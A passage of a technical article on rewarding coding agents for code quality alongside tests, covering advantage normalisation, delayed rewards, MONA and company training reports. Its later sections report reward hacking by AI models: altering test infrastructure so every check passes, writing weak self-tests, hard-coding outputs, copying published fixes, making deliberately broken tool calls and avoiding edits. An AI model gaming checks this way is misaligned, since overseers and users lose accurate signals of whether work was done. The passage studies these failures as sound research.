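The weight λ cancels here, and it also cancels when every rollout passes, since subtracting the mean removes the extra 1 from each reward. Setting λ to 0.01 to be safe therefore produces the same update from these groups as setting it to 10.

Suppose a group contains four failing patches with quality scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85. At λ = 0.01, the best and worst rewards differ by only 0.001, but their advantages are +1.41 and −1.41. The failing patch with the highest quality score is reinforced more than twice as strongly as patch A was in the original group, where it got +0.58 for solving the task. Groups on hard tasks often consist entirely of failures, so these small quality differences could determine much of what the agent learns from those tasks.

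When every rollout passes, some of this effect is useful because the agent can now learn to prefer A to B. But if the patches are equally good and the grader's scores differ by a random 0.01, the update is still at full strength.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the model behind the company's coding agent, says it does not divide by the standard deviation because doing so would cause small differences in behaviour to be "massively upweighted" among equally correct rollouts. Without the division, the advantage among such rollouts is λ(q_i − mean(q)), so it still scales with λ, and the tidiest failure above gets +0.0005.

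Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, also leave out the division when they train models to write faster code. They were concerned that a single fluctuation in measured running time could otherwise decide the update for a whole group.

Giving quality credit only to passing patches solves the problem for groups in which every patch fails, because all their rewards are zero. It doesn't help when every patch passes, so a designer might want both changes.

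### Normalising each reward separately

Another remedy is to standardise correctness and quality separately within the group, and only then add them. GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) does this. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use it as the baseline for their own method and write its advantage as

A_i = w_c × (c_i − mean(c)) / std(c) + w_q × (q_i − mean(q)) / std(q)

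followed by a second normalisation over the whole batch. A term is zero if its standard deviation is zero. In a group of failures, only the quality term remains, but it still carries its weight. At w_q = 0.01, the tidiest failure gets 0.014 instead of 1.41, before the batch normalisation rescales all the advantages together.

Separate normalisation can worsen the ranking of failing and passing patches, though. For the original four patches with equal weights, GDPO gives A +1.39, C +0.24, D −0.72 and B −0.91, so D, which fails, again ranks above B, the passing copy. D overtakes B once the quality weight exceeds about 0.93 times the test weight, compared with 1.54 for the plain weighted sum. The threshold is lower because the quality scores vary less than the test results, and standardising gives both the same spread. Setting the quality of failing patches to zero before normalising puts B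 back above D at any positive weight.

Wang and colleagues' method, SA-MRPO (Saturation Aware Advantage Reweighting for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization), also lowers the weight of a reward that is close to its maximum:

new weight = w × (1 − s)^γ

Here s is the reward's average over the batch, as a share of its possible range, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. With γ = 0, the method is GDPO. The adjustment is meant to stop easy goals, such as producing the right output format, from competing with correctness after the model has mastered them.

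For a coding agent, correctness might saturate first. Suppose 90% of a batch passes its tests and average quality is 0.6. With γ = 1, the weight on tests is multiplied by 0.1 and the weight on quality by 0.4, so quality counts four times as much relative to tests as the designer specified. That may be desirable if the tests are reliable. But with these multipliers, D would overtake B at a quality weight of only 0.23. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not force the model to keep what it has already learned.

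Their experiments show that an easy second reward can make a model much less accurate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. Before this training, the model averaged 47.8% on four benchmarks. Training on the summed reward with ordinary GRPO lowered this to 33.2% and shortened the average response from 2,212 tokens to 834. GDPO reached 42.6%, still worse than no training, and SA-MRPO reached 49.9%.

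The results for code were much closer. Wang and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for the share of tests passed and one for running without errors. Compared with GDPO, SA-MRPO raised the test pass rate from 10.6% to 12.9% on Codeforces, from 19.2% to 20.6% on CodeContests and from 53.2% to 53.8% on APPS, but lowered it on TACO. With SA-MRPO, programs also crashed slightly more often on APPS, Codeforces and TACO. Neither reward measured how easy the code was to change, so the experiment tests a way of combining rewards but not whether it makes code more maintainable.

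### Training on an analyser's score

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, did include maintainability in the reward. They combined existing Python tools with checks of their own, covering complexity, unused code, missing documentation, security weaknesses, slow loops and poor error handling. Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for an informational note to 10 for a critical fault. If W is the total, the quality score is

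q = 1 / (1 + W)

A single low-severity finding has weight 1 and halves the score from 1 to 0.5. Going from ten such findings to eleven lowers the score by less than 0.01. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to remove the last warning from nearly clean code and almost none to start improving bad code. The formula also counts findings without dividing by the amount of code, so longer programs tend to score lower. Duplicated code isn't among the example problems that Robeyns and Aitchison list, and an analyser that doesn't check for it wouldn't penalise B for its copy.

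They used a weighted sum:

R = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

The ratio of the quality weight to the test weight is 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.67, which is above the 1.54 at which D overtakes B. If both were formatted correctly, D would earn 0.675 and B would earn 0.65. D would earn more if it passed some of its tests.

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 synthetic Python problems, each model once with the quality term and once without it. They compared the two versions on held-out problems.

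| Model | Quality without → with the term | Share of tests passed without → with the term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that quality improved with no loss of correctness, but OLMo lost more than a quarter of its test score. It was the weakest model at passing tests, so it probably had the most groups in which quality was the only thing left to improve. This is a plausible explanation for the drop because the training divided by the standard deviation, but they didn't test it.

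The same analyser that supplied the reward also measured the quality gains in the table. To check for reward hacking, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models in random order, without saying which model wrote each one. The raters preferred the model trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

This is good evidence that the analyser's score didn't rise only through tricks that people would dislike. It doesn't show that the code was easier to change, because the raters chose whichever snippet looked better and didn't have to modify either one. In one published pair, the preferred style has type hints, no unused import and an early return for empty input, all of which a reader can see at a glance. The Qwen model trained for quality also passed more tests, so some raters may have been responding to correctness.

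*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) attaches each linter warning to the words in the code that caused it. An unused import lowers the reward for that line rather than for the whole rollout. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 46.0% to 65.3% on a set of short Python problems. But the training also rewarded syntactically valid code, passing tests and matching the reference program's data flow, so it is unclear how much the linter helped. The results cover only correctness and don't show whether the code became cleaner.

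If quality is the only reward, the best strategy can be to write nothing. An empty file has no complexity, duplication or warnings, and would get a perfect score from Robeyns and Aitchison's formula. With REAL, a 2025 method that uses program analysis as a reward, the model produced empty code or comments when quality was the only reward.

### Rubrics that choose among passing attempts

A designer can also use quality to select training examples instead of including it in the reward formula. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model compares several possible next steps at each point in a rollout and picks one to continue. It judges them by whether the agent follows a sound workflow, gathers useful information, plans well and avoids careless errors. Huang and colleagues then discard every rollout that fails its tests and fine-tune the agent on the rest.

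A 36-billion-parameter model solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified before this training. Fine-tuning on 500 rollouts selected by tests alone raised the rate to 36.6%, and the best version with the rubric reached 42.6%. So selecting rollouts on more than test results doesn't have to conflict with correctness, as long as rollouts that fail the tests can still be rejected.

However, the rubric assesses how the agent works, and the grader could see the reference patch. An agent that reads the right file sooner can succeed more often without writing better code. Huang and colleagues report fewer execution errors and shorter rollouts, but no measure of the finished code's quality.

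### What experiments on code speed can tell a designer

The most direct comparison of reward formulas comes from training models to write fast programs. Rewarding speed raises the same problem as rewarding maintainability, which is how to add a second quality without losing correctness. But the two qualities can conflict, since an optimised program may be harder to understand. A designer can also measure speed by running the program, whereas every maintainability score described so far is a proxy.

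Chambon and colleagues trained models on competitive programming problems with a dataset of tests built for the purpose. Ordinary tests check correctness, and larger inputs make differences in running time measurable. The speed score ranks each program against human solutions to the same problem. After 10,000 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model produced these results on held-out problems:

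| Reward | Correct | Correct and as fast as the top 50% of human solutions | Correct and as fast as the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Threshold: correct *and* fast enough | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Speed bonus only if correct, all or nothing | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Speed bonus only if correct, continuous | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Weighted sum | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
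| Speed only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The weighted sum lowered correctness by 11 points because it rewarded wrong programs for being fast. Both kinds of gate kept correctness at about its original level while making the programs much faster.

A continuous bonus did worse than an all-or-nothing one, even though it should carry more information. Chambon and colleagues think that coarse steps filter out noise in the running times before it can affect training. Rubrics and learned graders are also noisy, so coarse steps might help with quality scores too, but the best step size would depend on how the grader's errors are distributed.

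Widening the gap between wrong and correct programs didn't help either. Wrong programs earned −1 in all three continuous versions. Raising the lowest reward for a correct program from 0 to 0.33 and then to 0.5 left correctness at 47.1% and then 46.4%. The share of correct programs in the top half fell from 24.3% to 21.9% and then 21.4%. The larger gap left less of the reward range for differences in speed.

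The threshold looks riskier for correctness in larger models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 60.0% correctness when trained on the improved tests alone, but only 55.7% with the threshold. A graded bonus for correct programs reached 59.6%, with somewhat smaller gains in speed. Chambon and colleagues describe the threshold as preserving correctness because they compare it with the 54.8% reached by a model trained on the original, weaker tests. With another 32-billion-parameter model, CWM, the threshold lowered correctness by only 1.3 points.

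A threshold that is too demanding can also leave the model with little to learn from. When Chambon and colleagues based each test's time limit on the speed of the human solutions, so many groups had no successful rollout that the researchers stopped training after 5,000 steps. Correctness was between 31.0% and 35.5%, compared with 40.9% and 42.9% for two other speed rewards at the same stage. Even with more workable thresholds, 40% to 50% of groups could give no signal at the start of training.

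### Levels that also rank the failures

Ordered levels address that shortage by giving failed attempts different rewards. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, short for reinforcement learning from performance feedback, rank failures by how far the program gets:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No usable program | −0.05 |
| Doesn't compile | 0 |
| Crashes when run | 0.05 |
| Runs but gives a wrong answer | 0.10 |
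| Correct | 0.15 to 1.26, depending on speed |

The main term in a correct program's reward is the fraction of the runtime gap it closes between a slow baseline and an expert's program. If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's program takes 2 and the model's takes 4, the model's program closes 6 of the 8 seconds, so this term is 0.75. Beating the baseline adds 0.16, for a total of 0.91, and matching the expert would add another 0.10.

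The highest reward for a failure is only 0.05 below the lowest reward for a success, while rewards for successes span more than 1.1. Consider a group with two very fast programs (1.26 each), one correct but slow program (0.15) and one that gives a wrong answer (0.10). The usual formula gives the slow program an advantage of −0.96 and the wrong one −1.04, so training discourages the correct program almost as much as the wrong one. A designer who wants to protect plain but correct patches would need a much wider gap between failure and success, which would leave less room to reward quality, as in Chambon and colleagues' experiment.

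Jing and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,413 programming tasks and tested it on 306 tasks from different families. Training with the combined reward raised the share of correct programs from 11.1% to 54.6%. It also raised the average share of the speed gap closed, counting failures as zero, from 8.1% to 38.6%. Rewarding only correctness raised these two measures to 50.0% and 29.0%, and rewarding only running time raised them to 37.9% and 24.7%.

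The full reward and the correctness-only reward differ by just 14 correctly solved tasks. The difference in speed is more convincing. About 85% of the correct programs were faster than the baseline with the full reward, compared with 63% with the correctness-only reward.

It's harder to tell which parts of the reward mattered. Removing the 0.16 bonus for beating the baseline lowered correctness from 54.6% to 40.5%, well below the result of rewarding correctness alone, even though only correct programs could earn the bonus. Each version was trained only once, so chance could account for much of the drop. Jing and colleagues say their results cannot establish that each component is necessary. On another benchmark, the trained model's programs ran 3.9% faster than the original model's on problems that both solved, a modest gain compared with the improvement on the training benchmark.

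### What companies say they reward

Companies that train commercial coding agents say they combine tests with quality grades, though their accounts are hard to check. In *Introducing SWE-1.5* (Cognition, October 2025), Teo, Jha and colleagues argue that training only on tests leads to "AI slop", meaning wordy code with too many error handlers and other bad habits. They say they trained SWE-1.5 with ordinary tests, rubrics for code quality and approach, and an agent that operates the finished product in a browser, and that many tasks used all three.

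Experts also tried to fool these graders, and Cognition patched the weaknesses they found. Cognition reports that several rounds of this considerably reduced the number of bad solutions accepted, but it gives no figure for the reduction and no measurement of SWE-1.5's code quality. Teo and colleagues describe the training as relatively small and expect larger effects on quality in later models. The announcement therefore shows what Cognition wanted to reward more clearly than it shows how the reward affected the code.

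Cursor says it rewards Composer 2 for correctness, succinctness and following software engineering principles. It also adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalizes poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. Another penalty rises with the amount of work in a rollout, but more slowly as the rollout gets longer, so it penalizes unnecessary steps most on easy requests.

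During training, Cursor's staff watched for unwanted habits in the model and occasionally added rewards to correct them. For example, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor's description of the style rewards gives no weights, so outsiders can't tell how much correctness the model would give up for style. Composer 2's benchmark results also reflect further pretraining on code and a large reinforcement learning run, so they can't show what the style rewards contributed.

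### Testing the claimed gains

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of AI-written code, published between July 2021 and October 2026. Only 70 measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve. Correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower in about a quarter of the reported improvements, and nearly three in ten came with no information on correctness. Kadam also found that optimising a single automated quality score invites gaming, such as reinforcement-learning policies writing trivial code.

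Many studies also compare a technique that uses several model calls with a baseline that uses only one. Kadam's alternative is best-of-n sampling, in which an unmodified model makes n attempts and a ranking program, here relying heavily on a code analyser, picks the best. With equal budgets of 4, 8 or 16 calls, best-of-n matched or beat each of five techniques (prompting for quality, planning, self-revision, a reviewing agent and retrieval) in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, on measures that the ranking didn't optimise.

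Fine-tuning and repeated revision from analyser feedback clearly beat best-of-n, but only on the number of issues reported by their own analysers. A separate model acting as judge rated the code from the feedback loop lower for every model Kadam tested. Robeyns and Aitchison's human ratings are valuable because they provided a second measure that the training didn't optimise.

Kadam then compared 66 prominent techniques with best-of-n on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 improved their main target over a single attempt, but only one beat best-of-n by more than the 95% interval, and 22 did worse. With 66 comparisons, we would expect one or two such wins by chance even if none of the techniques were better than best-of-n.

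A quality reward can still be worthwhile despite these results, because a trained model that only equals best-of-n could be cheaper to use. Best-of-n requires n attempts at every task, whereas a developer pays for training once.

Best-of-n can also select D. On both Gemma models that Kadam tested, best-of-n passed fewer hidden tests as the number of samples grew, because a larger sample is more likely to include tidy code that doesn't work but ranks first when quality is weighted. For a fair baseline for a quality reward, an evaluator would sample several patches per task from a model trained on tests alone, discard those that fail the visible tests and keep the one with the highest quality score. The evaluator would then compare this baseline with the quality-trained model on hidden tests and on a quality measure that wasn't used for training or selection.

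## Rewarding effects that appear after the task is finished

A quality score estimates how much extra work a patch will cause later. A designer could instead wait until somebody changes the code again and penalize the agent for the extra work the patch actually caused. The penalty's effect on the agent depends on how heavily the reward discounts the future.

Suppose a shortcut saves 1 unit of work now and adds 0.1 units to each of the next 20 changes. It costs 2 units in total, so a patient owner would avoid it. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If each change counts as one step, the later cost is worth

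0.1 × (γ + γ² + … + γ²⁰) = 0.1 × γ(1 − γ²⁰) / (1 − γ)

| Discount factor per change | Value of the later cost now | Does the shortcut pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | Yes |
| 0.93 | 1.02 | About break-even |
| 0.99 | 1.80 | No |
| 1 | 2.00 | No |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortcut would have a net benefit even if the changes never stopped, because the later losses would add up to only 0.9. Some discounting is reasonable, since code can be removed before it causes those losses. If each change had a 7% chance of replacing the shortcut entirely, the expected later loss would equal the figure in the 0.93 row.

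A reward that ends with the task has the same effect as a discount factor of zero, whatever factor the training software uses. The amount of discounting also depends on the unit of time. If a change takes 100 tool calls and the factor applies to each call, a factor of 0.99 per call amounts to only 0.37 per change, and the later penalty shrinks to about 0.06. To break even, the factor would have to be about 0.9993 per call.

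To penalize an agent for problems its code causes later, a designer has to include later changes to that code in the training data. The agent could make several changes in a row, a second agent could extend its code, or the designer could collect signals from real users.

### Several changes in one episode

SWE-CI and SWE-Milestone already have agents build on their own code, but only to evaluate them. In training, each change could earn its own test result plus the discounted results of the changes after it:

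R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

No published training run seems to have rewarded a coding agent for how later changes to its repository turn out. The closest method is probably SAGE, from *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan et al., 2025). Its agent operates simulated apps by writing short programs, and can save a function that works and call it in a later task. Each rollout covers two similar tasks. The agent earns an extra point on the first task if both tasks succeed and the second uses a function saved from the first. It earns an extra point on the second task if that task succeeds using such a function.

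Suppose SAGE were applied to the invoicing program and the next request needed the export code. If only the agent that inherits patch A completes that request by reusing the code, the first-task rewards for A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 1 and 0. SAGE subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1, and A now ranks above B and C without a quality grader.

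SAGE's model completed 72.0% of the tasks in the standard test set, compared with 69.2% for a model trained with GRPO and no function library. It completed all three tasks of a scenario 60.7% of the time, compared with 51.8%, and wrote 59% fewer tokens. The bonus doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the library itself saves work. Wang, Yan and colleagues also had to fine-tune the model on successful attempts by more advanced models before the reinforcement learning could work. The bonus rewards any reuse that ends in success, even if writing new code would have been just as easy.

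They kept the chains to two tasks because training on longer ones would have taken considerably more compute. Repository work takes much more. *WEAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) merged several related pull requests into single tasks, which gives an idea of how long such an episode would be. Agents used an average of 1.7 to 12.2 million tokens per task, depending on the model and harness. At 5 million tokens per rollout, a group of eight would use 40 million tokens to produce eight rewards.

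Those rewards can also be nearly useless if they are all-or-nothing. When Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models on their merged tasks with a pass/fail reward, the solve rate rose by at most 0.7 points over the fine-tuned starting models. They did better with a reward based mainly on Graph Credit, a form of partial credit in which a part's score can't exceed the score of any part it depends on. Suppose a task has three parts in a chain, and the agent passes half the tests of the first and all the tests of the other two. The plain average is 0.83, but Graph Credit is 0.5 because the first part's score caps the other two. Finishing the first part would add 0.5 to Graph Credit, about three times the 0.17 it would add to the plain average, so the agent has a stronger incentive to finish it.

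With this reward, the solve rate rose by 3.7 points for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger. About 1 point came from a training schedule based on task complexity. However, the agent receives the whole request at once and submits a single patch. The reward encourages it to complete the parts that other parts depend on, but not to make them easy to change for a request it hasn't seen.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) has the agent work through a chain of up to five pull requests, carrying its own edits forward from one to the next. But it uses the results for supervised fine-tuning, and keeps an attempt if a model judges the patch close enough to the developers' version. An early patch therefore gets no credit for making a later one easier. Fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on 239 of these samples raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.8% to 63.2%. The chains were limited to five because success rates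 were low. An agent that completes each change half the time completes five in a row only 3% of the time.

Even when there is enough compute to run the whole chain, it's hard to tell which change deserves the credit. If every change in a five-change episode shares one total reward, a bad first change leads training to discourage a good fifth one. The formula above avoids this by counting only what comes after each change. Group-relative training has a further problem, because attempts at the second change no longer start from the same code. An agent that inherits a mess and handles it well may still score below the group's average, so training discourages good work. Comparing several attempts from each inherited version would fix this but require even more rollouts.

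### A second agent that extends the code

Credit is clearer when one agent writes the patch and another builds on it. The agent in training writes a patch, and a second agent with fixed weights then tries to make another change on top of it. The first agent learns from the result. If every patch in a group faces the same follow-up request, subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the effect of that request's difficulty. This applies the paired comparison from CodeThread and SWE-Maintain during training.

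*CODESKILL* (2026) uses this arrangement for written skills instead of code. It trains one model to write and revise skills for a coding agent, and rewards it partly for how well a fixed agent performs with them. Training took 500 update steps and used 660 different tasks, so a reward that depends on another agent's success is practical at a modest scale. For code, the follow-up requests could resemble those in *MaintainCoder* (2025), which tests programs by changing their requirements and checking whether the modified version works.

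The follow-up runs use most of the compute. Four runs on each of eight patches add 32 rollouts to the original eight, bringing the total to five times the original number. They delay the reward by the length of a second rollout, which is short compared with waiting for a real customer.

Four runs still give a very noisy score. If the second agent succeeds about half the time, their average has a standard error of 25 percentage points, while the average loss from building on agent code was between 5 and 6 points in both paired studies. But training doesn't need an accurate score for every patch, because independent errors partly cancel over many patches. The 1,250 runs per version needed to detect a 5.6-point difference could be spread over about 310 patches of each kind. The training loop described at the beginning would produce that many in roughly five steps.

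That estimate is optimistic. It assumes that the patches divide into two kinds and that an agent's own patches differ as much as agent code differs from human code. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many runs. More importantly, Pan and colleagues found most of the loss where the inherited code already failed earlier tests, and a designer can find those failures with far less compute by running the tests. The remaining difference of 1.4 points would take about 16 times as many runs to detect, and may not exist. A second agent is therefore most useful as an occasional check, or for code that later requests are very likely to touch.

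The second agent also has to be about the right strength, because if it completes every follow-up request or none, all the patches get the same score. Because the second agent never changes, the first might learn to write code that suits only that agent.

### Cursor's training on real users

Cursor trains its coding model on what real users do with the model's output. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that a user's computer is much easier to simulate than the user. The company first applied the method to Tab, its code-completion model, and then to Composer.

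Cursor starts each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer. It turns the users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It checks the new version for significant regressions on its own evaluations, and releases it if the results are good. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

The speed matters because it lets the model learn mostly from its own recent behaviour. Feedback on an older version is about choices the current model might no longer make. Jackson and colleagues say that even fresh data is noisy and needs large batches, and that using older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

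They compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the announcement doesn't include sample sizes, error margins, or how long an edit had to remain to count as persisting. It also doesn't specify whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. Some of the drop in dissatisfied messages could come from faster answers instead of better code.

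The users' reactions did not prevent reward hacking. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Presumably, training discouraged ordinary failures on hard tasks but not broken calls, so broken calls became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

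Composer also learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking about an unclear request is often right, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The share of interactions with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

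They argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than on a benchmark, because users are trying to get something done and will object. Each attempted hack then works like a bug report. This is convincing for faults that users notice, such as an agent that stops editing, but much less so for patch B, because its export works and the user may never open the file with the copied formatting code.

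The Qwen team also trains on user feedback. *The Verification Horizon* calls users the most faithful judges of whether an agent did what they wanted, and reports improvements on five internal benchmarks, including a gain of 13.3 points on a private one. Like Cursor's results, these are the company's own measurements, and they don't show that the code was easier to change later.

### Does code that survives deserve a reward?

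Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour. An edit that persists that long has passed a quick review by someone who wanted the result. This is useful evidence of correctness, and perhaps of style, but weak evidence of maintainability. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer background tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

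Measuring persistence over months wouldn't solve the problem, because code may persist when it is good, when nobody has needed to change it, or when nobody dares to. When the invoicing program needs a different decimal separator, someone edits the shared function in patch A, which then counts as modified. If they forget to edit the copy in patch B, that copy persists, and a reward for persistence would favour patch B.

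Survival is also hard to interpret in studies of open-source projects. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that code written by agents under human supervision stayed unmodified longer than human code, mostly because of GitHub's Copilot. At any given time, Copilot's code was about 35% less likely to be modified (hazard ratio 0.653, 95% interval 0.459 to 0.954). Copilot's code may have been better, or people may have used Copilot for parts of a project that rarely change.

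For Cognition's Devin, the same study found no detectable difference. The comparison within repositories covered only 31 projects, and could have detected a difference only if Devin's code was modified at less than about a third or more than about three times the human rate. Survival is a poor basis for rewarding a single edit if it is this hard to measure across whole projects.

A better signal would be how much effort the next change takes, or how often it introduces a bug. But this feedback arrives very late. The snapshots in SWE-CI are 233 days apart on average, long enough for more than 1,100 of Cursor's five-hour cycles. By then the model that wrote the code would have long since been replaced. Crediting the original edit would also be difficult, because other people would have changed the project since. Human developers made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code in the survival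 study, so a bad outcome could easily result from their decisions rather than the agent's.

### Longer horizons and multi-step reward hacking

Another risk of including later changes in the reward is that the agent can learn to influence how its later work is judged. For example, if the agent writes tests during the first change and the training system uses them to grade the second, it can earn more reward by writing weak tests, even if they look acceptable.

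*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking and defines it as an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to be rewarded. It can be harder to detect than a single-step hack because each step may look harmless and the early steps can make the later evaluation less reliable.

Their method, MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the agent's incentive to plan such strategies. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each step to maximise its own reward plus the rewards of later steps. MONA deliberately sets the discount factor to zero and adds an overseer's judgement instead:

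step's total = its immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of its future value

The overseer can be a person, a model or a hand-written rule, but must make the estimate without observing the step's consequences. In the opening example, the shortcut gets an immediate reward of 1. If the overseer estimates the later harm at 1.8, the total is −0.8 and the agent learns to avoid the shortcut. If the estimate is 0.5, the total is +0.5 and the agent is still rewarded for taking it.

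If each whole task is treated as one step, a reward that combines tests with a maintainer's rubric already has this form. The rubric score is a prediction of how much work the code will cause later, and the agent's reward does not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

### When an agent writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on short Python problems with a Gemini 1.5 Flash model. In the first step, the model wrote ten tests from a description of the problem. Another model scored them for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. In the second step, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the solution passed. The model also received small penalties for writing too few tests or overly long code.

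With ordinary reinforcement learning, the second reward also influenced how the model wrote tests. The model learned to write correct tests that all had the same expected output. For a function that recognises prime numbers, for example, it could test only primes, so a program that always answers "yes" would pass. The training reward rose, but the solutions did badly on high-quality held-out tests.

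With MONA, only the test score influenced the test-writing step. The model's training reward was lower, but its solutions did better on the held-out tests. The two methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the second reward affected the first step. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. The model tried the hack during training with both methods, but MONA didn't reinforce it.

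The setting was artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this probably affected what it learned. The task, two steps on a short problem, was also far simpler than a series of changes to a repository.

Another of their experiments is relevant to using a second agent. A model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary whether to approve the loan. In the data, nationality helped predict the right answer. The hacking returned when the overseer's estimate came from running a fixed copy of the model on the summary and scoring its decision. The model learned to describe applicants more or less favourably according to nationality, and the fixed copy responded to the difference. A reward based on a second coding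 agent has the same structure, so fixing that agent's weights doesn't make the reward safe.

### What MONA gives up

The agent can learn only long-term strategies that the overseer recognises as valuable. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with a famous move that human experts first took for a mistake when the Go-playing program AlphaGo made it. A coding agent might likewise find an unusual design that makes later changes easier, but it would earn no extra reward for the design unless a reviewer could see why it helps.

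MONA also doesn't prevent hacks within a single step. In the test-writing experiment, the model could still hard-code the expected outputs in its solution, as patch C does. A model trained with MONA also still has an incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people may not be able to understand. They don't recommend it for today's systems, for which they would first increase monitoring.

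A designer can also choose an intermediate horizon. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in a simple grid game where an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice. Hacking became more likely as the agent planned further ahead, but the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the overseer's estimates were less accurate. For coding, this suggests counting the results of one or two later changes and using a forecast for the rest. Nobody seems to have tried that on a repository.

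The forecast is the weak point, since complexity and similar metrics mostly failed to predict which code would cause trouble. But an imprecise forecast can still be useful for training. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped coding rollouts early and had a model predict from the unfinished work which ones would pass their tests. When the model ranked two rollouts, its ranking matched the test results only about 60% to 65% of the time. Even so, the agent trained this way solved 51.6% of held-out tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete rollouts, and its training used 52.7% fewer tokens. That figure doesn't count tokens from the earlier completed rollouts that Yao and colleagues used to build the grading criteria.

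Predicting whether a rollout will pass its tests is much easier than predicting how much trouble a change will cause next year. A designer could use paired experiments like SWE-Maintain to find which of a reviewer's criteria predict later trouble, and then keep those criteria fixed during training. Repeatedly updating them from the agent's later results would bring back the dependence on outcomes that MONA is meant to avoid.

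## How agents exploit these rewards, and what habits training leaves

Hard-coding the test invoices, as patch C does, is only one of the shortcuts that agents in training have found.

### How an agent passes tests without solving the task

An agent can write special cases for the tests' inputs. In the training data that Rajan audited, one patch skipped the exact item a test checked. Another detected the tests' random numbers and returned prepared answers from a table.

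An agent can also alter the tests or the programs that run them. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained models in coding environments they had deliberately left exploitable. In one environment, which checked solutions in many different ways, the models replaced a basic system program so that every check reported success. Yudelson and Ivanov had expected the variety of checks to prevent any single trick from working everywhere.

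Agents can also solve tasks built from a project's history by looking up the fix, because the project has already published it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an agent that had to fix an import bug in the testing tool pytest. The agent installed a later release of pytest and read the fix there. A patch copied this way may be good code, so neither tests nor a maintainer's review would find fault with it. But the agent has practised looking up answers instead of debugging, which won't help a user whose bug nobody has fixed yet.

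Bad tests make cheating more likely. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking, includes a few problems with several correct answers where the tests accept only one, sometimes an arbitrary one. Agents hacked these problems much more often than the others. An honest agent is unlikely to pass such tests, so taking them out of training removes a reason to cheat.

### How many tasks can be exploited

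Rajan measured the opportunity for cheating by asking models to write patches that pass a task's tests without solving the issue. Rajan gave the models the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the beginning of the reference fix. A patch counted as an exploit only if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on further inputs.

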